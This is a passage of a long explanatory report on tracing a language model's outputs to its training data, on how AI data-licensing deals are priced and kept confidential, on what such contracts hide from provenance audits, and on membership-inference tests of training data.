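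Post-training changes the parameters again, so a pretraining document's influence has to survive it. Bao and colleagues extend influence functions to two stages by assuming that the fine-tuned parameters minimise the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters, θ_pt:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the exponent above). Removing a pretraining document first shifts the pretrained parameters by some amount Δ_pt, which the ordinary influence formula estimates. The fine-tuned parameters then shift by

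Δ_ft ≈ α × (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ × Δ_pt

H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and adding αI raises the curvature by α in every direction. If α is 1, a tenth of the original shift remains in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 9, and all of it remains where the loss is flat. A pretraining document therefore loses most of its influence over behaviour that the fine-tuning data strongly determines, and keeps its influence over everything else.

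Bao and colleagues' final formula omits the first α. This doesn't change the ranking of documents, because the factor is the same for all of them. But the scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change, and a payment scheme might need that amount.

The penalty is a simplifying assumption, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include one. To justify it, Bao and colleagues checked two pairs of public models and found that fine-tuning had changed the parameters by no more than 8 per cent of their overall magnitude. In a test of tracing facts to their sources with a 560-million-parameter model, the two-stage formula did better than the ordinary one when the damping term was small. With a large damping term, the two performed almost equally, and even the best results were far from perfect.

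They also tried the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that had wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The Wikipedia article that the method ranked as most influential said that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. The article was relevant, but paying its writers for this answer would reward them for a mistake that their article corrects.

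A frontier model may go through several more training stages, each of which would add another Hessian and another set of approximations. Nobody has shown that the assumption of small changes holds across all these stages.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model generates the answers it then trains on. If a document had been missing from pretraining, the model would have produced different answers, received different rewards and trained on different text. The influence formula, however, treats all the other training data as fixed.

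Suppose a mathematics textbook raises a model's chance of solving a certain kind of problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and software rewards the correct answers. With the textbook, the model solves 81 per cent of the problems at least once, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. Without the textbook, it solves only 1.6 per cent at least once. Most of the finished model's skill may come from the combination of the textbook and the problem set, and no score for either one alone would describe that well.

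Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. A proxy study based on pretraining loss could therefore accurately measure how each source affects that loss and still be wrong about which sources matter to customers.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

When a developer trains on text that another model generated, attribution credits the generated text. If the other model rephrased a newspaper article, good records would let the developer pass some of the credit back to the newspaper. But the rephrasing model also added something it had learned from its own training data. Crediting that data would require a second attribution study, on a model that may belong to another company.

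Influence functions are also mathematically awkward to apply to generated text, because they assume that a small change in the data causes a small, smooth change in the result. A slight change to the rephrasing model's parameters usually leaves a sentence unchanged, but occasionally it replaces a word, and the rest of the sentence may then differ too.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, sometimes avoids that difficulty. If the new model learns to match the older model's probabilities for every token, the connection between the two is smooth, and an analyst with the older model's weights and training data could in principle trace the data's influence through both. If the developer has only the older model's written answers, the analyst can trace influence back only as far as those answers.

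### How much confidence do the results deserve?

Rankings of broad sources, such as code against news, deserve moderate confidence. A developer can test them by removing each source from small models, at under 1 per cent of the cost of a frontier run, and can check important decisions with a branch near the end of training. The main danger is that a ranking reverses, as Matlin and colleagues describe with repeated text. A ranking is most trustworthy when it holds across several model sizes and the small models repeat their data about as often as the final run will.

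Detecting harmful data also deserves moderate confidence, provided that the developer removes the suspect material and tests the result. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, removing the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but seriously damaged the model's general ability. The approach succeeded only after the team scored individual tokens instead of documents and corrected for ordinary words that had received high scores by accident. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise warn that a high score can reflect another feature that tends to occur alongside the one under investigation. A classifier built to recognise harmful text may still work as well for less money.

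Estimates of what one supplier's archive is worth warrant low confidence. If the 20,000 case reports on a rare disease average 5,000 tokens each, they make up a hundred-thousandth of the hypothetical corpus. A 10-billion-parameter proxy that sampled the corpus evenly would train on only about 400 of them. Their effect on a general test would be too small to distinguish from noise, although a test about that disease might reveal it. The developer could give the archive more weight in the proxy's training data, but would then be measuring a different mixture. Adding up the scores of individual documents doesn't solve the problem, because such sums often give the wrong value for a group of documents and vary with the attribution method.

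Setting a price is also difficult because, as Matlin and colleagues note, data that helped to build a skill in the past may add little to a model that already has it. The archive that most influenced the last model need not be the most useful one for the next, so compensation for past training and the price of a new licence would require separate estimates. A developer could use a branch near the end of training to find out whether an archive is worth having at all, which may be enough to decide whether to buy it.

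Claims that a particular output came from a particular document deserve very little confidence. Li and colleagues tested such attribution on GPT-2 with only 1,024 training examples, removing 50 of them one at a time and repeating each removal with 50 random seeds. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the true effects. Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages in a full pretraining corpus. For 51.5 per cent of facts, at least one of the ten top-ranked passages supported the fact, which is impressive for a search of that size. But when their model correctly answered that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

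An output that reproduces a long and distinctive passage is an exception, because an ordinary text search can find the matching document. But if several websites carry the same passage, the search can't show which copy the model learned from.

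## How are data deals priced, and could attribution scores set the payments?

Publishers and developers sign contracts without settling any of these measurement problems. They negotiate a price and usually keep it confidential. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known deals and found prices for only 16, which total about $677 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73.

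### The published figures

The best-known figures vary a good deal in reliability.

| Deal | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's data licences, early 2024 | $203 million in total | Reddit's stock-market filing |
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Press reports |
| News Corp and OpenAI | Up to $250 million over five years | Press reports |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years | Offers to authors; press reports named Microsoft |
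| New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press reports; the companies gave no price |
| Associated Press and Anthropic | Unknown | Press report of the deal, from two unnamed sources |

Only Reddit's total, $203 million, comes from an official financial document. The filing gives it as the combined value of contracts lasting two to three years. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" this money by early 2024, but it had yet to earn most of it.

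Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that News Corp also receives substantial credits for using OpenAI's models, so the News Corp figure isn't all cash. Because credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, the deal may cost it less than the headline $50 million a year.

Public lists of deals contain mistakes too. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists the deal between HarperCollins and Microsoft at "$5K", but that is the price of one book, and the author gets half. It also lists both the *Financial Times*'s deal with OpenAI and Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft at "$450M ARR" (annual recurring revenue). This looks like a copying error, because Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the same figure for the yearly revenue of Mercor, which supplies expert-made data.

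It is unclear even what Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press (AP) covers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report in the trade magazine *Adweek* that the companies signed shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It says that the deal covered polling data for election night and that the *Adweek* report mentions neither results nor the AP's archive. A Chinese account of the same report, IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), says Claude displays live results. Neither company disclosed the price or the length of the contract. Other deals become public by chance. The magazine publisher Condé Nast's former chief executive revealed its multi-year deal with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

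### Forms of payment

Jia and colleagues found that buyers often pay a lump sum, and that the published terms of the big news deals include no extra payment if the developer trains another model or earns more than it expected. Other buyers pay a fixed annual fee. Neither arrangement requires the two sides to measure anything. The publisher is paid even if no user ever asks about its articles, but it gets no share of the developer's later success.

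Payment per use requires counting the uses. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a website post its terms in a file that crawlers read. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a site using RSL can charge each time a crawler copies a page, or only when an AI company uses the page to generate a response. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon in 2026.

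Revenue-sharing deals give publishers part of what users or advertisers pay. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes a scheme where the AI search company Perplexity pools subscription revenue and gives publishers 80 per cent, divided partly according to visits and citations in its browser. The start-up ProRata offers publishers half of its subscription revenue. A large percentage can still produce very little money. Rob Kelly, who keeps a record of 99 licensing deals, said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

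Some sellers want customers more than fees. Under the review site Yelp's deal with OpenAI, ChatGPT's answers include a button that lets users request a quote from, say, a plumber. Each request gives Yelp a sales lead.

Whatever form the payment takes, it usually goes to the rights holder. Only six of Jia and colleagues' 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and the volunteers who wrote Reddit's posts received nothing. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a paper that makes the same complaint about training licences under European copyright law.

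### From training to retrieval

Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while in September 2026 training was the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent. Retrieval suits payment per use because the software has to fetch an article before using it and can log each fetch. Training leaves no comparable record of which articles a model draws on when it answers.

The shift is probably smaller than Kelly's numbers suggest. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so he is comparing two different things. Open Data Labs also labels 22 deals from 2024 as retrieval, all with Microsoft or Perplexity, so retrieval was already common if you count each publisher separately.

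Demand for training data has also continued. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) reported in June that Google was seeking wider rights from publishers, including the right to train on their work. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), the Australian publisher Scott Purcell cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that 52 per cent of crawler requests were for AI training, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. These figures measure copying, most of it presumably unpaid, but they suggest that developers still want the material. When a contract covers both uses for a single fee, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fee is for training.

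### Yahoo's collective licence

The clearest example of usage-based payment so far began on 12 November 2026, when the group behind RSL relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit with more than 3,000 publishers and other content owners as members. Its first commercial customer is Yahoo, for an AI search tool called Scout.

Yahoo pays one fee for access to everything in the collective, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so that new companies can afford to join. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo pays. 久遠 (2026), in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*, reports that members join free, choose which licences to accept and keep any deals of their own, and that the collective's running costs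 are 10 per cent or less.

The collective then divides the money among publishers based on how the tool used their content and whether the answer credited them, according to a passage quoted by Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. For example, a publisher may earn less for an article used to check a fact than the AP would for detailed election results displayed with credit.

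Suppose Scout earns $10 million and Yahoo's fee is 20 per cent of that, or $2 million. After spending 10 per cent of the fee on running costs, the collective has $1.8 million to distribute. Suppose also that members get one point for each fact check and five for each passage displayed and credited, and that their points total 60 million. Each point is then worth 3 cents. A local newspaper that Scout displays and credits 20,000 times would get $3,000, and an encyclopedia that Scout uses for 20,000 fact checks would get $600. These numbers are all invented, since neither the fee nor the actual weights are public.

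The points measure use, which may differ from contribution. If twenty newspapers carry the same election results, the one that Scout displays gets all the points, though any of the others would have worked as well. The encyclopedia may prevent a serious error and still earn a fifth as much per use.

In *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), Leeds presents the scheme as the opposite of a "black-box payment experiment". That fairly describes the allocation rules, as far as they are public, but the fee has not been disclosed. Even if it were, it might be a poor guide to what an outside developer would pay, because Yahoo, the first customer, is also listed in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) among the publishers that the collective already represented in April. The analytics firm Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing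 could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue, based on an economic model and the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has joined the scheme.

### What sets the price

In a negotiation, the buyer won't pay more than it would lose by walking away, and the seller won't accept less than the sale would cost it. The price falls somewhere in between, depending on who can better afford to wait. For an archive that developers have already copied, the seller's minimum may be close to zero. The buyer's maximum depends heavily on circumstances. Suppose an archive would add $10 million to a developer's profit by improving its model:

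| Circumstances | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|
| Nobody else can supply the material | $10 million |
| A scraping company sells a legal copy for $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The scraped copy carries a 10 per cent risk of $30 million in damages | $3.025 million |
| Nobody else can supply it, and a rival with exclusive rights would take $8 million of the developer's existing profit | $18 million |

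The archive would improve the model by the same amount in every row.

Purcell gives a real example of the second row. The data company Bright Data lists scraped news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. His own magazine, *Man of Many*, has published more than 10,000 articles, which cost millions of dollars to produce and would sell for about $25 at that rate. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that free public collections hold prices down in a similar way.

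Legal risk pushes prices up. Ehsan reports that Anthropic settled with book authors and publishers in 2025 for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. A developer that saw a one in ten chance of paying that much for another book would have reason to offer up to $300 for a licence, even if the book added nothing to its model. Some deals openly resolve legal disputes, as when the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. But the threat is only credible from publishers that can afford to sue. Ehsan notes that the *New York Times* booked $4 million in AI litigation costs.

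The AP's deal with Anthropic shows the value of fresh data. Anthropic had long argued that fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, covered its use of publishers' content. But publishers were blocking its crawler, and IT之家 reports that the lack of new articles limited Claude's answers to questions about current events. Articles scraped earlier can't supply new polling data, for example. If Claude only looks up the AP's data and isn't trained on it, however, the data's marginal contribution to the trained model is zero, whatever Anthropic paid.

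### Paying by attribution

Attribution scores can divide a sum among suppliers, but they don't determine how large the sum should be. In practice, the parties have to negotiate the total first.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes a "Shapley Royalty Share" for AI-generated art. For each new image, it scores every possible group of artists based on how likely a model trained on that group's work would be to generate the image. An artist's share of the payment depends on how much adding their work raises the score, averaged over the possible groups of other artists. The scores don't account for the image's quality. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) also gives the model's developer a share, but acknowledges that the calculation becomes unworkable with many contributors and that outsiders lack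 access to the data and training of large models.

Commercial schemes mostly measure something simpler. Adobe pays bonuses to photographers whose stock images trained its Firefly model, based on how many images they have submitted and how often customers have licensed them. Both numbers are easy to count, but neither measures influence on the model. In music, the Swedish collecting society STIM introduced an AI licence in 2025 that relies on software from the company Sureel to trace generated songs to the recordings behind them. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, has an agreement with Bria, an image-generation company. According to thehuman2ai's *News/Media Alliance* (2026), the agreement covers articles that Bria's business clients retrieve for their own AI assistants, and splits revenue equally using data on which content contributed to each output. ProRata uses a proprietary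 algorithm to calculate how much each source contributed to an answer.

Shapley-style royalties would pay people whose work shaped a model without being copied in its output, and who have difficulty bringing ordinary copyright claims. If the royalty pool grew with revenue, suppliers would share in a model's success, and a small developer would not need millions of dollars in advance. The four axioms also give the parties a principled rule to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit. The case for these royalties would be much stronger if the scores were accurate for frontier models.

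#### Sellers can inflate their scores

Copying an archive raises its owner's Shapley share, and there are more powerful ways to cheat. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) tested two on image classification and text generation. The first requires some knowledge of the data's distribution and raised the cheater's payment by at least 200 per cent. The second requires only the ability to query the model. It exploits attribution methods' tendency to give unusual examples high scores, and raised payments by 185 to 643 per cent. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) also shows how to raise the influence scores of chosen examples.

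#### The payer can lower them

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, asked whether a developer could still reduce what it owed if a neutral third party did the scoring with authentic copies of the data and the actual model. They trained a small model, NanoGPT, on 20 out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as works that earn royalties and five as free. At each of 1,000 points in the model's output, the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples shared the payment equally.

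The developer trains the model further on the royalty-earning books and makes it unlearn the free ones. Yu and colleagues found that gradient methods can give low scores to text that a model has learned well. Unlearning the free books raises their scores.

| Further training | Authors' share of $1, by TRAK | Authors' share of $1, by LoGra | Next-token accuracy on the authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
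| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% |
| On the authors' books | 65 cents | 67 cents | 60.5% |
| Plus weak unlearning of free books | 47 cents | 61 cents | 58.0% |
| Plus strong unlearning of free books | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48.4% |

The authors' original 72 cents is close to their 75 per cent share of the books, so paying by the number of books would have given them almost the same total.

Keating and colleagues emphasise the 62.5 per cent fall in the last row. It seems an unlikely commercial strategy, since the model became much worse at predicting the books it was supposed to exploit. However, another language model recognised the authors' styles in its output more often than before.

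The milder result in the second row may be the more realistic threat, because a publisher would probably see nothing suspicious in extra training on its own books. That step alone cut payments by 7 to 9 per cent, which would be $3.5 million to $4.5 million on a contract worth $50 million a year. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as large in a frontier model.

#### Most payments would be tiny

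An article of 1,000 tokens is one ten-billionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on royalties and divided it evenly by length, the article would earn 10 cents. Attribution would give some articles more and others less, but for most of them the error in the score would probably exceed the payment. Collectives reduce the cost of making many small payments but don't increase the amount each work earns. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that for training, it often makes more sense to price a whole corpus or category of material, because single works contribute a negligible amount. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, goes further, arguing that licensing is feasible only with large, concentrated rightsholders and can't supply all the text a leading model needs.

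#### The payer usually computes the score

Keating and colleagues assume a neutral scorer, which is generous because the developer normally holds the weights, the corpus and the logs, and can choose the attribution method and the utility function. A publisher can partly check retrieval because its own servers record crawler visits, which *Man of Many* measures with a service called TollBit. Publishers have no equivalent way to check how their work is used in training.

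### Who gains from hidden prices?

A large developer knows what it has paid dozens of publishers, but each publisher may know only what it was paid. Jia and colleagues argue that this puts small sellers at a disadvantage, and that buyers can lose too, because material they would have paid for never reaches the market. Experience of earlier deals helps sellers. Kelly thinks the *New York Times* was quick to sue OpenAI because it had learned what its content was worth from a $100 million deal with Google.

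The prices that become public are also misleading, because they come mostly from the biggest deals. Purcell complains that company boards treat News Corp's contract as the market rate, when a medium-sized independent publisher could expect low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best. In April 2026, RSL's organisers described most publishers' compensation as "effectively zero".

The reply is that secrecy lets a buyer pay one seller more without raising the price for the others. Suppose a developer pays 50 publishers $1 million each, and one of them holds out for $3 million. If the price stays private, agreeing costs an extra $2 million. If it becomes public and the other 49 demand the same, agreeing costs an extra $100 million, so the developer refuses. Public prices would also let the few large buyers see what their rivals pay, which might discourage them from bidding higher.

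This argument is sound, but it applies mainly to sellers that a developer can't easily replace. A small publisher with ordinary articles is unlikely to win a premium through secrecy and would gain more from knowing what similar publishers receive. A collective gives it some of that benefit without publishing individual contracts, because one negotiator acts for thousands of members and knows the total fee.

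## What do confidential data deals hide from a provenance audit?

Hidden prices can hurt sellers, but they don't stop anyone from tracing where a model's training data came from. A provenance audit asks which works a developer used, who made them, whether the makers and owners agreed, and how the material changed before training. A confidential deal can keep six things from the auditor:

| Hidden part | Question it blocks | Who knows the answer |
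|---|---|---|
| Price | None | Buyer and seller |
| Existence of the deal | Did this owner give permission at all? | Buyer and seller |
| Works covered | Does the permission include this book, article or image? | Buyer and seller |
| Permitted uses | Could the developer train on the works, or only retrieve them? | Buyer and seller |
| Seller's rights and consents | Did the people who made the material, or appear in it, agree? | Often only the seller |
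| Processing | What did someone remove, merge or rewrite before training? | Seller and developer, each for its own part |

The list of works matters most, because most of the other checks start from it. A newspaper's archive may include agency reports, freelance photographs and readers' letters, all with different owners. An auditor who doesn't know which of these the newspaper handed over can't look up the owners, ask whether they agreed or search a dataset for the text.

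HarperCollins's 2024 deal shows that knowing the price does little to help a provenance audit. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported the fee, the three-year term and the even split between author and publisher, but not the buyer's name. According to The Bookseller, the news first came out when the writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted an email from his agent, which described the buyer only as "a large tech company". HarperCollins's statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), described the works as "select nonfiction backlist titles". Authors could find out about their own books, since HarperCollins needed their consent. But an auditor with only a finished model and HarperCollins's books could not have worked out which books the publisher had licensed, or whether the model's developer was the buyer.

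Eight of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected don't name the buyer, which makes them hardly more useful than secret deals to an auditor who starts from a particular model. Open Data Labs gives further details of such cases. Oxford University Press confirmed only that it was working with companies that develop language models. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, mentioned a third AI deal while answering questions about its half-year results but did not name the customer.

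The permitted uses can be unclear even when the terms are public. In October 2026, Meta announced commercial terms that covered websites "associated with" business accounts on Facebook, Instagram and its other platforms. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* that Meta then removed the word "train" and limited the stated use of scraped content to "advertising and business products". Publishers still objected, and Meta postponed the start by three weeks to explain the changes. It maintains that the update does not affect how it crawls websites. An AI model can itself be a business product, so removing "train" does not clearly rule out training. The law firm Venable similarly warns in *Contracting for AI Model Training* that permission to "improve" or "enhance" a service in a software contract can be enough to authorise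 training on a customer's data.

Consents are harder to check because the deal usually doesn't include them. Jia and colleagues cite a 2017 ruling by the UK's Information Commissioner that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had not adequately informed people that DeepMind would use their data. An auditor could not have learned what the hospital told its patients from its agreement with DeepMind.

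### How the Condé Nast deal came to light

Some deals become public only when someone leaks them. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, told an internal meeting of about 5,000 people that the company had signed a multi-year AI licence with Meta. Davies reported the deal on 30 November 2026, relying on two unnamed people. Fischer (2024) had also relied on unnamed sources to report Meta's earlier agreement with Reuters, in *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters*.

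The disclosure showed that Meta had some kind of permission from Condé Nast. But an auditor who knows only that a deal exists can't tell whether it covers a century of *The New Yorker* or only current product reviews, or whether freelance writers and photographers had given Condé Nast the right to license their work for AI.

Meta's other deals are not much clearer. Davies writes that in December 2025 the company signed seven, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., to "incorporate their content" into its language model Llama. That could mean training, retrieval or both. An executive at People Inc. called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which describes how Meta pays but not what it does with the articles. People Inc. has also told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of quarterly revenue from "licensing and other"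 sources. Reports to investors therefore reveal some information about money, which an auditor doesn't need, and very little about the works.

Publishers often announce their data deals, but a deal that has been neither announced nor leaked can't appear in any public list. No one outside the companies can say how many such deals exist.

### Clauses on confidentiality, provenance and audits

The contracts between large publishers and developers are not public. Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe the terms of many AI licences as "strictly confidential", but report that agreements routinely include rules on usage reports, attribution, and how long the developer may keep the data. A publisher may therefore receive regular reports on how its data is used but be unable to share them.

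A few data sellers publish their standard contracts. One is Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022), for material used to train speech, language and vision models. Several of its clauses would affect an audit:

- Both sides must keep confidential information secret during the contract and for three years afterwards. The contract does not define "Confidential Information", so a cautious buyer might treat almost everything as covered.
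- The buyer may not try to find out the source of the data or how Defined.ai compiled it.
- Defined.ai does not guarantee that it owns the data. It does promise to cover the buyer's losses from some infringement claims, but caps its total liability at what the buyer paid.
- Defined.ai can end the contract at once if the buyer disputes its ownership.
- When the contract ends, the buyer must delete or return the data.
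- Either side may disclose confidential information to a court or regulator, after giving the other a chance to object.

The ban on finding the source is the most serious obstacle, because it means the buyer knows no more about the data's origin than the public does. A developer with such a contract could open all its files to an auditor and still be unable to show who recorded the voices or wrote the text. If it raised doubts about Defined.ai's ownership of the data, it would risk losing the licence. The deletion clause can also leave a later auditor with a model but no copy of the data used to train it.

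ContentX (2026), a smaller seller, likewise bars buyers from trying to discover the "source materials, methodology, composition or contents" of its datasets beyond what they need for permitted use. It acknowledges that some of the data comes from other companies, so the buyer can't see at least one earlier step in the chain of permission. Its published contract still has placeholders for the company's state and address. Large developers can probably negotiate better terms.

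In Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, the Californian lawyer Sergei Tokmakov says he now asks sellers for a provenance file, a structured record of where the data came from, when and how the seller collected it, how the seller filtered or redacted it, which risky parts it removed, and which consents or licences apply. An auditor could use this file to answer most questions about the seller's side of the deal. Sellers resist, so he suggests that the buyer get a summary at signing and be able to request the full record if a third party makes a claim. The full record would stay confidential.

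Tokmakov also asks sellers to guarantee that nobody in the dataset has opted out of such use. Most cannot do so with confidence, so he accepts a guarantee that they know of no opt-outs. This is much weaker, because a seller with poor records can give it honestly.

Audit rights usually belong to the seller. Under Defined.ai's contract, the seller may inspect the buyer's records, and for two years after the contract ends the buyer must keep the records needed to calculate what it owes. The *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025) from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, calls record-keeping and audit rights critical for revenue-sharing deals. Such clauses help sellers check payments, but they don't give authors or the public any right to inspect the seller's own records.

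### Is the contract or the developer the larger obstacle?

If every data contract became public while developers kept their training records secret, an auditor would learn which works developers had permission to use, but not which of those works they trained on, how often or in what form. The auditor would also learn nothing about scraped material, which has long made up most pretraining data and comes with no contract.

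Suppose instead that the contracts stayed sealed and developers published complete training records. The auditor could search for any book or article, see when the model trained on it, and see how the developer filtered the data. Owners who found their work could check whether they had permitted its use. The auditor would still not know the terms of each licence or whether the seller had the consents it needed, but could examine the whole corpus instead of only the small part that developers bought.

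The developer's own secrecy is therefore the larger obstacle for most provenance questions. It is largely voluntary, because no supplier's contract prevents a developer from listing the websites it scraped. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of the open-weight models Llama and Qwen do not provide the training data and its exact order. When a developer leaves a supplier's name out of a public summary, as Anthropic does, outsiders can't tell whether a contract requires the omission or the developer prefers it.

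Contracts matter more when a seller withholds information about its rights and consents from the developer, because the developer then can't reveal it. They also matter more when a developer wants to be open but has agreed not to release or describe licensed material, though it could still publish everything else.

Defined.ai's confidentiality terms make an exception for courts and regulators, which suggests that contracts hinder official investigators less than they hinder everyone else.

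### Why suppliers can't check their own valuations

A supplier knows more about its deal than an outside auditor does, but if its payment depends on an attribution score, it is little better able to check that score. Computing the score with influence functions requires the model's weights and the rest of the training corpus, while the supplier has only its own documents and any queries it writes.

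Open weights solve part of this problem by letting the supplier calculate gradients for its documents and queries and estimate the curvature from public text. But the supplier can't tell how closely that text resembles the actual training corpus. It also can't tell how many other suppliers provided the same material, and a Shapley value depends on that number. Suppose a news archive is worth 6 units. Its owner should get 3 if one other supplier has the same news, but only 2 if two others do, so an owner credited with 2 can't tell whether the developer has underpaid it. The developer could settle the question by showing the owner the other archives, but the contracts for those may be confidential too.

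The supplier also can't retrain the model with its archive left out, because that would take the rest of the corpus and, for the hypothetical frontier model costed earlier, about $42 million. It doesn't normally acquire a stake in the model that might entitle it to inspect it, either. Under Microsoft's annotated template for data agreements, the supplier licenses to the buyer any rights it may have in the trained model and gets no interest in models the buyer later develops with it.

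An ordinary financial audit could confirm that a developer paid the agreed percentage of its revenue or counted retrievals correctly, but an auditor would have to repeat the calculation to confirm an attribution score. Promises about the rest of the corpus are similarly hard to verify. According to Publishers Weekly, the buyer in HarperCollins's data deal agreed not to train on pirated content, but HarperCollins can't check this from its own records.

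### Membership inference

Outsiders who can't see the corpus can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in its training data. Training on a text makes it more predictable to the model, so in the simplest version, an unusually low loss on a document suggests that the model may have trained on it. But the loss is also low on a formulaic press release that wasn't in the training data, so a useful test has to distinguish text the model has trained on from text that is easy to predict anyway.

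Early results made it look easier to identify a model's training data than it was. On one popular benchmark, the training examples were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the other examples were articles from 2023. Wang and colleagues recount that a simple word-based classifier with no access to the model identified 94.7 per cent of the training examples, while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others, just by telling old articles from new ones.

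To avoid this, they took a checkpoint from partway through the training of Pythia, a family of open models, and compared text used before that point with text used after it. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets differed only in whether the checkpoint had trained on them. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random text from the first set scores higher than a random text from the second. Guessing gives 0.5. Six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing.

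More powerful methods compare the model with reference models, some trained on the document and some not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their tests, which used 128 reference models each, beat guessing (an AUC of 0.5), but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions and was 0.553 for the largest model. Training 128 reference models the size of the hypothetical frontier model would cost about $5.4 billion.

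In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled test on OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens of training before post-training. They compared the result with the institute's published run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

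The inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's in 85 per cent of the 4,832 pairs in the main analysis. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents outside the training data correctly flagged only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. If an auditor used that threshold to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of which the model had trained on, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

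The method worked better in some conditions. With a separate threshold for each type of source, it detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers. Repetition also helped, and the method detected 79 per cent of a small sample of papers that the model had trained on eight times.

Collections were much easier to detect than individual documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting the insertions at the 5 per cent significance level. This is the most encouraging result for publishers, who usually want to know about thousands of articles. However, it relied on an almost perfect reference model. With the published checkpoint from before this stage of training as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. An outsider studying a closed model would have no such checkpoint and might not get the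 token probabilities that the test requires.

The publisher would also need comparable articles that it knew the developer had not used. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of training still became more predictable by 0.042 units per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023 units. Without good comparisons, a publisher could easily mistake the effect of its competitors' articles for the effect of its own.

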